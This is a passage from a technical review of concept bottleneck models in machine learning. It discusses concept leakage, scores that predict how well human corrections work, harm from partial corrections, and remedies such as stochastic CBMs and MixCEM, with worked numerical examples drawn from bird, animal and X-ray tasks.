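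A more direct test would be to predict the labelled concepts from the residual values alone, in models trained with and without L_int. If the hypothesis is right, L_int should make those predictions less accurate. The concept AUC of 93.65% shows that the hybrid model's concept values predict the labelled concepts well, but the 500 residual values could predict them just as well.

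## Whether more leakage means less benefit from correction

Both sides accept that leakage can spoil a correction, but they disagree about whether a leakier model should be expected to benefit less. Parisini and colleagues make the strongest quantitative case that it should. They describe their leakage scores as "strongly predictive of model behaviour under interventions".

### Scores for leakage and for the response to correction

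The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is built on how much more a concept's value reveals about the task than its true label does. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is built on how much more it reveals about another concept:

CTL, for concept i: I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)

ICL, for concepts i and j: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) − I(C_i; C_j)

Each score combines these differences over all concepts, or all pairs of concepts, into one number per model.

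In the either-or example, where the value 0.45 meant "c₁ is absent but c₂ is present", the CTL difference for the first concept was 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits. The ICL difference is also 0.5 bits. The two true labels are independent, so I(C₁; C₂) = 0, but ĉ₁ reveals c₂ in the half of cases where c₁ is absent. Both scores can therefore measure the same leak, so they shouldn't be added together.

The third score, S_int, measures the response to correction:

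S_int = A_ref − A_full

A_full is the model's accuracy after a full correction. A_ref is the accuracy of a separate head trained and tested on true concepts. A score of 0 means the corrected model does as well as this head, and 0.30 means it does 30 points worse.

S_int is a shortfall at the end of the intervention curve, which is not quite the same as a lack of benefit. If A₀ is accuracy before any correction, the gain from correcting everything is

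A_full − A₀ = (A_ref − A₀) − S_int

When the concept set is incomplete, the first term can be negative. Suppose a leaky model reaches 90% accuracy on the majority task with only two of its three concepts labelled, where the true labels allow at most 75%. If its accuracy after full correction is exactly 75%, S_int is 0, a perfect score, even though correction has lowered accuracy by 15 points. S_int measures how badly the head handles true values, but not the loss of leaked information that the true labels could not have supplied. That loss matters most to Espinosa Zarlenga's argument.

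S_int also covers only the endpoint of correction. It contains no information about harm after a partial correction, which Verghese and colleagues treat as a separate quantity.

### Models with the same accuracy and different responses

An alternative explanation is that models with a poor S_int are simply worse models. Parisini and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of models that were trained on the same data and nearly matched in both concept accuracy and task accuracy.

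| Dataset | What it contains | S_int, better model | S_int, worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Numbers computed from three hidden quantities; the task is whether at least two are positive | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Small white shapes on a black background | 0.000 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | One coloured object in a coloured room | 0.000 | 0.674 |

Within each pair, A_ref is the same because the data are the same, and A₀ is nearly the same because the pair was matched. So by the formula above, the difference in S_int is almost exactly the difference in what a user gains from correcting every concept. The differences are 30, 14 and 67 percentage points. The 67-point difference, for 3dshapes, corresponds to the fall from 100% to about 33% described earlier.

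Accuracy cannot explain the difference between the models in each of these pairs. A developer who looked only at concept and task accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either model.

The pairs are weaker evidence about what explains the difference. The two 3dshapes models had different concept weights, 0.1 and 0.01, and a small concept weight has other effects besides increasing leakage. The three pairs were also picked from a much larger collection of models, so they can't show how often accurate models respond this badly to correction.

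### The correlation study

Parisini and colleagues trained roughly 60 to 70 models per dataset and correlated each leakage score with S_int. The current version of the study has eight settings, including two sets of real images: the CUB birds and HAM10K, which has about 10,000 images of skin lesions. An earlier version used only generated data, and the common objection to that is now weaker.

They compared their scores with the older Oracle Impurity Score, the kind of measure that Galliamov and colleagues used on CUB to detect extra information about other concepts. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in S_int that a straight-line fit accounts for.

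| Leakage score | Lowest and highest correlation with S_int | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 24% to 71% |
| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 17% to 74% |
| Oracle Impurity Score | −0.06 to 0.82 | 0% to 67% |

In every setting, models with higher CTL or ICL tended to fall further short after full correction. The three scores are hard to tell apart at the top of the range. The newer scores look better mainly at the bottom, where the impurity score had no relation to S_int in one setting. One reason may be that the impurity score never uses the task label, so it can only detect task leakage that also appears as information about other concepts.

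The weakest statistical result is for CTL on TabularToy(0.75), a toy dataset whose three hidden quantities are strongly correlated. Its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two scores were unrelated, is 0.049. In the earlier version it was 0.059, above the conventional limit of 0.05. One borderline value is unsurprising among 16 correlations between the new scores and S_int, and the change from 0.059 to 0.049 means little.

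The p-value implies that the correlations were calculated from far fewer data points than there were models. All the CTL correlations are at least 0.49, and with 60 separate models a correlation of 0.49 would have a p-value below 0.0001. Under the usual test, a correlation that strong has a p-value of 0.049 only if there are about 16 data points or fewer. Presumably each point is an average over several training runs of the same design. With 16 points and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 0.8. The individual correlations are therefore much less certain than "60 to 70 models" suggests, though the fact that they all have the same sign lends some support to the overall pattern.

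The toy data also suggest why this setting might give a weaker result. When the hidden quantities are independent, the true label of one concept contains 0.19 bits about the answer, which leaves 0.81 bits that could leak into the concept's value. With a correlation of 0.75, a single label agrees with the majority about 88% of the time and contains 0.49 bits, so only 0.51 bits could leak. If the models differ less in leakage, any relation between leakage and S_int is harder to see.

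### Leakage that the scores can miss

CTL treats each concept value separately, but a head can combine them. In Havasi and colleagues' fur-and-tail example, every cat and every dog has both concepts. Suppose each picture has a level, equally likely to be any of the ten values from 0.70 to 0.88 in steps of 0.02. The encoder gives "tail" that level and "fur" a value 0.02 higher if the picture shows a cat, and gives "fur" that level and "tail" a value 0.02 higher if it shows a dog.

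The value for "fur" alone gives almost no information about the species. It identifies the species only at the extremes, 0.70 (always a dog) and 0.90 (always a cat), which together make up a tenth of the pictures. The CTL difference for each concept is 0.1 bits. Yet a head that checks which of the two values is larger is always right, so the pair contains a full bit of information about the species. If a user corrects "fur" to 1, that value becomes the larger one in every picture. The head then always predicts "cat", and accuracy drops from 100% to 50% even though the measured leakage is low.

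Debole and colleagues turn their comparison of two linear classifiers, one trained on predicted values and one on true labels, into a score, LEAK, that would catch this case. They repeat the comparison as they add the k concepts one at a time. If gap_ℓ is the lead of the classifier on predicted values with ℓ concepts included, measured by F1 score (a measure of classification performance), then

LEAK = (1/(k·Z)) · Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

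where Z rescales the result so that its maximum is 1. With both fur and tail included, the classifier on predicted values can compare the two numbers, and the gap becomes large. The price is that LEAK ignores whatever a linear classifier can't use, which mutual information does count. No single number is "the amount of leakage", and a correlation with S_int is always a correlation with one particular way of measuring it.

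### Why the correlation does not isolate leakage

In an ordinary CBM, a full correction overwrites everything the encoder produced, so A_full depends only on the head once the replacement numbers are fixed. The study correlates A_full with CTL and ICL, which depend only on the encoder, so the measures are linked only through training.

Independent training removes that link. CTL and ICL are the same as with sequential training, but the head learns from true concepts, as the reference head does. If the two heads have the same design, S_int is close to 0 no matter how much the encoder leaks, which is consistent with the independent training results in Havasi and colleagues' hospital experiment. In joint and sequential training, the head usually learns to use the leaked information, so CTL can work as a rough forecast.

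But the forecast might also work for other reasons. Parisini and colleagues produced their range of models partly by varying the concept weight λ, which can affect both leakage and S_int. A small weight increases leakage, but it also lets concept values drift away from 0 and 1, so a correction gives the head a value it rarely received in training. Even if erasing leaked information did no harm, models with a low λ could show both high leakage and a high S_int.

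They also varied the type of value that the head receives, which has the same double effect. Hard values limit leakage and train the head on the same 0s and 1s that corrections use, so both scores should be low. Logits leave more room for leakage, and the researchers also have to choose which values to use for corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga used +5 and −5 when training logit models for correction, instead of Koh and colleagues' percentiles. Parisini and colleagues don't specify their values.

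That choice can produce a poor S_int even without leakage. Suppose an encoder always outputs a logit of 8 for a present concept and −8 for an absent one, so each logit carries the same information as the true label. The correct output is yes only if two independent concepts are both present, and the head outputs yes when their logits add up to more than 12. The possible sums are −16, 0 and 16, so every decision is right. If a full correction replaces these logits with 5 and −5, two present concepts add up to only 10 and the head outputs no. Accuracy falls to 75% and S_int is 0.25. If the correction uses 8 and −8 instead, S_int is 0.

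This problem is worse if each data point is an average over runs of the same design, because the comparison is then entirely between designs, which differ in concept weight and value type. A better test would hold both settings fixed and check whether the runs that leaked more also benefited less from correction.

In another test, the researchers could correct each concept by writing in its value from a random training image with the same true label. These values would resemble those the head was trained on, but any extra information they encoded would be about other images. If accuracy fell as far as it does under a standard correction, erased information would be the likelier cause, whereas if most of the drop disappeared, the likelier cause would be that standard corrections write values unlike those in training.

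The result is still informative. Earlier sections gave a mechanism by which leakage causes this damage, and the study found the predicted pattern in all eight settings, including the two with real images. Erased information probably accounts for some of the damage, but how much is still unknown. A designer who lowered CTL without changing how the head is trained might see a smaller improvement than the correlations suggest.

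### Why some leaky models respond well

The models in the correlation study were ordinary CBMs with one number per concept, and they weren't trained for correction. Espinosa Zarlenga changed both and got leaky models that respond well to correction on the reduced bird task and on others, such as CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically labelled concepts. The two sets of results are compatible because the correlation only describes what tends to happen in one family of models under its usual training, and leakage need not have the same effect elsewhere.

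For an ordinary CBM, training with the intervention loss L_int directly targets what S_int measures, since both L_int and A_full describe the model after a full correction. If this training succeeds, S_int approaches 0 regardless of what the encoder leaks, leaving little variation in S_int for CTL or ICL to predict. The user can still lose leaked information by making a correction, as in the majority task.

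Models that store extra information where a correction doesn't overwrite it are a different case. Parisini and colleagues found leaky embedding models with an S_int near 0. After a full correction, a Concept Embedding Model still has information from the image, whereas the reference head receives only the true labels. The corrected model can therefore match the reference head by using the corrected concepts, or by ignoring them and predicting the answer from the rest of the vectors. S_int can even be negative when the surviving information lets the model perform better than the true labels alone allow, as it did in Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model.

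So a low S_int is less informative for these models than for an ordinary CBM, where a score of 0 at least shows that the head, given true concepts, decides as well as a head trained on them. Debole and colleagues developed LEAK because they regard leakage as a threat to interpretability, but they note that it is unclear whether designers should avoid it at all costs, since it has made models more robust to interventions in some settings. High CTL or ICL in an ordinary CBM that wasn't trained for correction is a good reason to test corrections before anyone relies on them. In a hybrid or embedding model, it mostly confirms the presence of extra information that the designers intended to include.

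## Whether correcting only some concepts is safe

S_int and the intervention loss L_int both describe a model after a full correction, which few users will make. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that users would have to correct about 13 of 28 concept groups per bird image to raise an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 68% to 90%. A person has to check each of those groups against the picture. Bogani and colleagues gave their models only six concepts to reduce this work. In both user studies by Furby and colleagues, people edited less over time, although lay participants kept editing more when the model's concepts were wrong.

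Even a full correction covers only the labelled concepts, so if the set is incomplete, the head still relies on the encoder's estimates of the unlabelled ones. Verghese and colleagues therefore treat full correction of an incomplete set as a kind of partial correction.

### How a partial correction can do harm

Verghese and colleagues define harm through the task risk R_S, the average task loss once the concepts in S have their true values. The intervention harm of correcting S is

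η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_∅ is the risk before any correction. A positive value means that the correction did harm on average. Full harm is the harm of a full correction, and partial harm that of a partial one. Because the definition averages over images, a correction with no harm in this sense can still spoil some decisions. It also uses the loss, so harm can occur while accuracy stays the same.

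Correcting only some of a model's concepts can do harm even when correcting all of them does not. Suppose a severity score is the sum of two findings, whose true values on one X-ray are 3 and 2. A shadow leads the encoder to estimate 3.5 and 1.5. The errors cancel, and the head outputs the right score, 5. If a radiologist corrects only the first finding to 3, the head outputs 4.5. Correcting the second as well brings the score back to 5. If the encoder's errors on these two findings usually offset each other, correcting only one of them does harm on average.

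The head in this example adds up the findings, which is the right rule and the one it would learn from true values, so independent training wouldn't prevent the problem. L_int wouldn't prevent it either, because the decision is already right after full correction.

A partial correction can also give the head an unfamiliar combination of concepts. If the encoder outputs "scales, no fur" for an animal with fur and no scales, correcting only the fur produces "scales, fur", which no animal in the training data has. Verghese and colleagues note that this can happen even with a complete concept set, and they consider it an important reason why L_int doesn't eliminate partial harm.

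### A true value that changes the meaning of the residual

Espinosa Zarlenga gives two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency. Verghese and colleagues prove that the fixed residual of a hybrid CBM can cause harm even if the model meets localisation exactly and sufficiency approximately.

Their proof uses one labelled concept C and one unlabelled property U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answer is a number, Y = C + bU, and taking b = 2 keeps the arithmetic simple. The encoder's estimate Ĉ is wrong with probability p, here 10%. The residual does not store U directly. It stores Z = Ĉ XOR U, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The head computes

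f(c, z) = c + 2(c XOR z)

Before any correction, Ĉ XOR Z always equals U. The head therefore outputs Ĉ + 2U, which is off by 1 whenever Ĉ is wrong and right otherwise. The mean squared error is 0.1.

Consider an input with C = 1 and U = 0, for which the encoder wrongly outputs Ĉ = 0. Then Z = 0, and the head outputs 0 when the truth is 1. A user now sets the concept to its true value, 1. Z is still 0, but the head computes 1 XOR 0 = 1, which amounts to decoding U as 1, and outputs 3. The same thing happens in every case where the encoder was wrong:

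| True C, U | True Y | Ĉ | Z | Output before correction | Output after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each error grows from 1 to 2, so its square grows from 1 to 4. Since 10% of inputs are affected, the mean squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the harm is 0.3. In effect, Z is encrypted with Ĉ as the key, and the correction changes the key without re-encrypting Z.

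Apart from rounding its outputs to possible values of Y, this head is the best one for uncorrected inputs, so poor training does not explain the result. Without rounding, the error is slightly lower before correction (0.09) and slightly higher afterwards (0.41). Correcting the example's only labelled concept is a full correction, but the same edit would be partial in a model with more concepts.

### How large "arbitrarily harmful" is

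Verghese and colleagues' claim that the harm can be arbitrarily large needs some qualification. Sufficiency requires the residual to supply the one bit about Y that C leaves out. When p is 10%, Z supplies only 0.53 bits once C is known, almost half a bit too little. The gap shrinks to 0.08 bits at p = 1% and reaches zero only at p = 0, when there is nothing to correct.

To keep the harm large as p shrinks, the proof increases b. The harm is (b² − 1)p, which has no upper limit. But a larger b also stretches the scale of the answer. C and U are independent and each has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of Y is (1 + b²)/4. Dividing the harm by this variance gives

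η / Var(Y) = 4p · (b² − 1)/(b² + 1) < 4p

For b = 2 and p = 10%, the harm is 0.3/1.25, or 24% of the variance of the answers, and it stays below 40% for every b. At p = 1%, it stays below 4%. So in this family of examples, getting closer to sufficiency limits the harm relative to the variance. The harm can grow without limit only in absolute units or relative to the model's original error, which the correction multiplies by b².

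The result also depends on using squared error. If the four values of Y were class names, the model would be right 90% of the time before and after the correction, because it would be wrong on the same inputs.

The theorem shows that approximate sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections are safe, but it is a weaker objection to L_int. With the residual used in the proof, no head could get the squared error below 0.36 after correction. If the residual stored U directly, that error could be zero, so training with L_int would favour an encoder that stores U over the one in the proof.

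### A loss that penalises each harmful step

L_int places no direct constraint on the states between no correction and full correction. Verghese and colleagues want every step to be safe, so that correcting one more concept never increases the risk, whichever concepts the user has already corrected. They add a monotonic intervention loss:

L_mono = E[ max(ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S, 0) ]

Here ℓ_S is the task loss on one image after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. The average is over training images and randomly chosen pairs of S and i. With 50 concepts there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets, so training samples only five steps for each batch of images. In a separate test, sampling more than five helped little.

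L_mono is stricter than its goal requires. If a correction lowers the loss by 0.5 on one image and raises it by 0.1 on another, the average risk falls, but L_mono still penalises the second image. A head that ignores the concepts altogether has an L_mono of zero, so L_mono must be combined with a term such as L_int, which rewards good decisions after correction. A model could also reduce the penalty by changing its concept estimates instead of its response to corrections. To prevent this, Verghese and colleagues block the gradient of L_mono from reaching the concept values, so that it trains only the residual and the head.

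They first tested the two losses on generated data with five labelled concepts and between two and 15 unlabelled ones. They trained 10,500 small hybrid CBMs, varying the weights of the losses and how much the task depended on the unlabelled concepts. With five labelled concepts, they could check all 32 sets of corrected concepts and all 120 correction orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Adding L_int made the mean full harm negative, so full correction helped on average, but partial harm remained. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int against full harm.

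These models had linear encoders and linear heads, which can't compute an XOR, so something else must have caused the harm. Offsetting errors are a likely cause.

### Frequent but small harms on bird photographs

For the test on real images, Verghese and colleagues trained three hybrid CBMs on each of their 80 sets of 50 bird concepts: one with neither loss, one with L_int and one with both losses. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, using the same 512 random orders for all the models.

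In models trained without L_int or L_mono, full correction raised the mean loss by 0.0198. In models trained with L_int, it lowered the mean loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through at least one harmful state. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4%. It also reduced the mean maximum partial harm, which is the harm in the worst intermediate state found for each model, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

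The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in loss above 0.00000001. The loss is the cross-entropy, so an increase of 0.0054 would lower the probability of a bird's true species from 80% to 79.6%, and one of 0.0004 would lower it to 79.97%. Both increases are averages over the test images, so the loss may have risen much more for individual birds. The 512 orders also cover only about 25,000 of the 10¹⁵ possible states, and one of the others could be worse.

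The benefits of correction were just as small. In the L_int models, correcting all 50 concepts would raise the same bird's 80% to only 80.15%. The loss from the worst partial correction was almost three times the gain from full correction. These models evidently made little use of the concepts, probably because the attributes, which were labelled separately for each photograph, left between 60% and 86% of the uncertainty about the species unresolved, as measured with a linear classifier. The residual channel could fill the gap with 32 values from a strong pretrained image network. A model that depended more on its concepts would gain more from corrections and might lose more from partial ones. The experiment is good evidence that partial corrections can still do harm in L_int models, but it provides little evidence of how large that harm would be in a model that depended more on its concepts.

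Adding L_mono did little harm in other respects. Accuracy before correction was 78.1% with both losses, between the figures for the other two groups. L_mono also reversed about two thirds of the increase in concept error that L_int had caused.

More incomplete concept sets tended to show more harm. All the sets had 50 concepts, so the number of concepts can't explain the pattern. When incompleteness was one standard deviation higher, full harm was 0.13 standard deviations higher, maximum partial harm 0.08 and the share of harmful orders 0.19. These effects are statistically clear but modest, though Verghese and colleagues call the association strong. On the generated data, greater dependence on unlabelled concepts was also associated with more full harm and a larger share of harmful orders, but not with a larger maximum partial harm.

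Random correction orders may not resemble the orders users choose. A radiologist would probably correct related findings together, while a random order can leave a bird labelled with two incompatible belly colours for many steps. Such states may have inflated the count of harmful orders. But L_mono was also trained on random orders, so a user who always starts with the most uncertain concepts may reach states that were rarely sampled in training. Verghese and colleagues list both as limitations.

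Other training methods also expose the head to partly corrected inputs. *TRACE*, the brain tumour model, randomly replaces individual basic concepts with their true values during training and penalises differences between the decisions with and without these replacements. In its ablation tests, removing this training reduced performance more than removing any other single component. Unlike L_mono, the penalty applies to any change in the decision, including one that fixes a mistake, so the method relies on the task loss to encourage such fixes.

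### Models that update the other concepts

Training the head to cope with half-corrected states is one remedy. The alternative is to avoid them by letting a correction change related concepts too, as the autoregressive encoder built by Havasi and colleagues already did. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a faster method. For each image, their encoder predicts a mean logit for every concept and a covariance for every pair, which describes how the two logits vary together. When a user corrects the concepts in S, the means μ of the remaining concepts change to

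μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (s′ − μ_S)

where Σ contains the covariances and s′ the logits that stand for the true values. The correction moves each remaining concept in proportion to how strongly it varies with the corrected ones.

Suppose the model gives "yellow body" a mean logit of −1 and "yellow crown" −0.5, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. A user corrects the body to "yellow", which the model represents by a logit of 2. This shift of 3 raises the crown's logit by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, from −0.5 to 1.9, and its probability from 38% to 87%. In a standard CBM, the crown's probability would stay at 38%, so the head would receive a yellow body with a crown that is probably another colour. The same formula could handle offsetting errors. If the covariance between the two X-ray findings were negative, reflecting their opposite errors, lowering the first from 3.5 to 3 would raise the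 second from 1.5 towards 2.

The choice of s′ matters more here than in a standard CBM. If "yellow body" has a logit of 3 and the 95th percentile is 2, confirming that the body is yellow lowers its logit by 1, and the model lowers its estimate for the crown as well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues prevent this by requiring the shift to go in the direction of the true label. They also limit the size of the shift so that one correction can't outweigh the encoder's predictions from the image.

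On CUB, CIFAR-10 and generated data, Vandenhirtz and colleagues' models improved faster under correction than hard CBMs and Concept Embedding Models, especially when users corrected only a few concepts. However, the embedding models were at a disadvantage because they were trained without the random corrections that normally make them responsive. The autoregressive model matched or overtook the new models only when nearly all concepts had been corrected, and it took 15 times as long to evaluate.

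Singhi and colleagues use a separate network that takes the partly corrected list of concepts and re-estimates the ones the user hasn't corrected. This network can be added to a CBM that has already been trained. With it, the model reached its final accuracy of 93.9% on CUB after about 16 corrections instead of 24, and 98% on the animal photographs of AwA2 after 12 instead of 19. The gain was smaller when the order of corrections differed from the one used in training, a weakness that Verghese and colleagues also suspect in L_mono.

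*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds the covariances to a finished CBM. Training this extra part took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the CBM itself. The normalised area under the intervention curve on CUB rose from 0.955 to 0.968. Training on random partial corrections raised it to 0.970 but took almost four hours. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) passes corrections along a causal graph of the concepts instead of using correlations.

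Results on CUB and AwA2 probably overstate how well these methods work. The tests use the same concept labels for every member of a species, so a few true values almost determine the rest. When individuals vary, spreading a correction to other concepts can introduce mistakes. For example, if a yellow bird has a black crown and the encoder recognised the crown colour correctly, correcting the body colour could change the predicted crown colour to yellow.

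### Updating the residual as well

None of these methods addresses the fixed residual in the XOR example. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) includes the residual values in the same joint distribution, so correcting a concept also changes the residual. The model is trained with a version of L_int in which the head receives the true concepts and the updated residual. The table gives accuracy before correction on the reduced concept sets (22 concepts for CUB and 9 for AwA2).

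| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept Embedding Model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

On the reduced CUB set, the new model was more accurate than the Concept Embedding Model after only a few corrections. After full correction, its accuracy exceeded 90%, close to that of the Concept Embedding Model.

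On AwA2, however, the first few corrections made the concept estimates slightly worse overall before further corrections improved them. The ordinary stochastic CBM behaved similarly on the full AwA2 set. This may be because Marcou and colleagues went back to setting corrected logits to the 5th or 95th percentile of their training values. A tenth of each concept's training values lie beyond these limits. For those images, confirming a correct estimate moves its logit the wrong way, and the logits of related concepts move with it.

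Updating the residual was also not enough to make corrections effective. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual from 20 values to 500 and left out L_int, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected, even though each correction could update the residual. With L_int, corrections improved accuracy well at both sizes. They did not compare these models with otherwise identical ones whose residual stays fixed, so it is unclear how much the update itself contributes.

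They acknowledge that the update has little effect if a concept and a residual value don't vary together within a single image. The XOR example shows how hard this condition can be to meet. Z matches Ĉ when U = 0 and is its opposite when U = 1, so the two patterns cancel over the whole dataset and the covariance is zero. To update Z correctly, a model would have to predict a positive covariance for some images and a negative one for others. Their architecture allows this, but their training doesn't specifically encourage it.

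## Whether corrections still help on unfamiliar inputs

Nearly all the intervention curves so far come from test images that resemble the training images. But a radiologist may most need to correct a model on an unusual image, such as a grainy X-ray in which a trained eye can still see the bone spur. Once the radiologist has set every finding to its true value, the grain should no longer affect the model's decision. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al.) shows that in leaky models it often does, because the leaked information also comes from the grainy image and remains after the correction. The paper calls this effect leakage poisoning.

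### Why noise survives a full correction

In a standard CBM, a full correction replaces everything the head receives. A noisy image and a clean one with the same true concept labels then give the head the same inputs, so it makes the same decision. The correction removes any leaked information, but it also removes the effect of the noise.

A hybrid CBM still has its residual values after a user corrects a concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head distinguishes a black-winged species from a pale-winged one using a wing value w, which is 1 for black and −1 for pale, and one residual value u, which stayed between −1 and 1 on the training images. The head outputs the black-winged species when 3w + u is above zero, so a corrected wing value always determines the decision on familiar images. On a noisy photograph of a black-winged bird, the encoder outputs w = −1 and u = −5. A user corrects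 w to 1, but 3w + u is then 3 − 5 = −2, so the decision stays wrong.

Concept Embedding Models (CEMs) are more vulnerable to noise than hybrid CBMs when concepts are corrected. In a hybrid CBM, the corrected concept value is exactly what the user entered, but in a CEM, a correction to "present" selects a vector that the encoder computed from the image. Noise can therefore distort the part of the vector that signals "present" as well as the extra information beside it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted a CEM's head inputs in two dimensions for clean and noisy bird images. The clean and noisy images formed separate groups, even after the oracle had corrected every concept.

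Sufficiency and localisation, the conditions for benign leakage, are defined by averages over one population of images, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that corrections will help on unfamiliar inputs. A model can meet both on clean X-rays and neither on grainy ones. Switching vectors preserves leaked information, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers an advantage of the CEM, but on a noisy image it also preserves the damage caused by the noise.

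### Results on noisy birds and animals

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained each model on clean images and tested it on clean and noisy ones. They made the noisy versions by changing up to 10% of an image's colour values to the maximum or minimum. The oracle corrected concepts in random order.

The table shows task accuracy before any correction and after correcting every concept, for the reduced concept sets (22 concepts for CUB, 9 for AwA2). IntCEM, from *Learning to Receive Help*, is a CEM trained on sampled series of corrections. MixCEM is the proposed remedy.

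| Model | CUB, clean | CUB, noisy | AwA2, clean | AwA2, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 56.5% → 79.6% | 5.4% → 79.6% | 76.3% → 69.6% | 15.4% → 69.6% |
| ProbCBM | 60.6% → 87.8% | 4.3% → 87.8% | 67.1% → 75.6% | 7.6% → 75.6% |
| Hybrid CBM | 72.1% → 87.5% | 4.8% → 24.3% | 89.4% → 92.4% | 18.1% → 28.6% |
| CEM | 74.4% → 92.1% | 6.8% → 44.6% | 90.1% → 96.7% | 17.4% → 35.5% |
| IntCEM | 72.6% → 96.1% | 8.0% → 78.0% | 88.7% → 96.8% | 20.0% → 42.1% |
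| MixCEM | 74.6% → 96.6% | 11.6% → 90.4% | 88.7% → 98.5% | 16.7% → 83.7% |

After full correction, the standard CBM and ProbCBM each reach the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones, as the mechanism predicts. ProbCBM's corrections insert learned vectors that are the same for every image. On AwA2, fully correcting the standard CBM lowers accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6% on clean photographs, where the leaked information was useful, and raises it from 15.4% to 69.6% on noisy ones, where that information had become useless or misleading.

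Corrections work well for the CEM on clean images, but on noisy ones the corrected model reaches only 44.6% on the birds and 35.5% on the animals. A separate network that receives only the true concepts reaches 87.6% and 76.4%. Someone with a noisy photograph and a full list of true concepts would therefore get much better results by giving the list to that network instead of using the CEM. The hybrid CBM does even worse than the CEM. However, its head made little use of the AwA2 concepts on clean images either, so poisoning may not be its only problem.

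Training with corrections helped IntCEM much more on the noisy birds than on the noisy animals. This training used only clean images, so it did not train the head to handle abnormal vectors. The intervention loss L_int should have the same limitation, since it also averages over the training images.

Labelling more concepts doesn't reliably solve the problem. The true labels of all 85 AwA2 concepts determine the species, and a fully corrected standard CBM was 99.5% accurate on noisy images, but the CEM reached only 44.8% and IntCEM 64.7%. On the full set of bird concepts, the CEM reached 96.1%, so the size of the effect varies widely between datasets.

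Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turn the comparison with the concept-only network into a general requirement called bounded intervenability. After a user corrects any set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts. This is a sensible minimum, but their estimate of it is probably too low when few concepts are corrected. They trained the concept-only network with each concept hidden 25% of the time, then used it with 80% of the concepts hidden, which almost never happened in training. Staying above the estimated minimum after one or two corrections is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the estimates for full correction don't have this problem.

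### How MixCEM limits the leak

MixCEM is a CEM that separates what a concept means in general from what the current image adds. For each concept, it works as follows:

1. It learns one vector for "present", c̄⁺, and one for "absent", c̄⁻. These are fixed after training and are the same for every image.
2. From the image x, it computes two further vectors, r⁺(x) and r⁻(x), which can hold leaked information.
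3. From all four vectors, it estimates the probability p that the concept is present.
4. It adds the image-dependent vectors to the fixed ones with a weight that depends on its certainty: c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x), and likewise for c⁻.
5. It mixes c⁺ and c⁻ according to p, as in a CEM. A correction sets p to 1 or 0 in this last step.

H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, which is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose it because concept predictions were clearly less certain on noisy images than on clean ones. The correction must not change the weight in step 4, because setting p to exactly 1 there would make the entropy zero and let the whole image-dependent vector through.

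In the black-wing example, suppose the fixed vector contributes 3 to the sum after the correction and the image-dependent vector would contribute −5 at full weight. If the encoder's own estimate was p = 0.5, the weight is 0 and the sum is 3. At p = 0.1, the weight is 0.53 and the sum is about 0.3, so the decision is still right. At p = 0.01, where the encoder was confidently wrong, the weight is 0.92 and the sum is −1.6, so the correction fails as before.

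The method therefore depends on the encoder having low confidence on abnormal images. To make its confidence more realistic, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use held-out data to rescale each concept's logit after training, which is called Platt scaling. The held-out images are clean, so this doesn't guarantee realistic confidence on noisy ones. The weight also suppresses leaked information in normal images where the wing is merely hard to see, just as it does in abnormal ones.

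Training adds two safeguards. The prior error trains the head to make the decision using only the true concepts and the fixed vectors. MixCEM also randomly drops image-dependent vectors during training, and at test time it averages the decision over 50 random selections of these vectors.

It isn't clear which of these parts contributes most to the improvement. In tests on a quarter of the bird training data, giving the prior error too little weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Random dropping made little difference there, though it helped considerably on the CelebA face photographs. Corrections also worked well in MixCEM without Platt scaling. None of these tests removed the entropy weight, so the prior error may explain much of the improvement.

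### What MixCEM gains and costs

After full correction on noisy images, MixCEM was more accurate than the CEM by 46 points on the reduced bird task and 48 points on the reduced animal task. It also beat the concept-only network by about 3 and 7 points respectively, so it must have used some information from outside the labelled concepts even on noisy images. A standard CBM can't do this after full correction.

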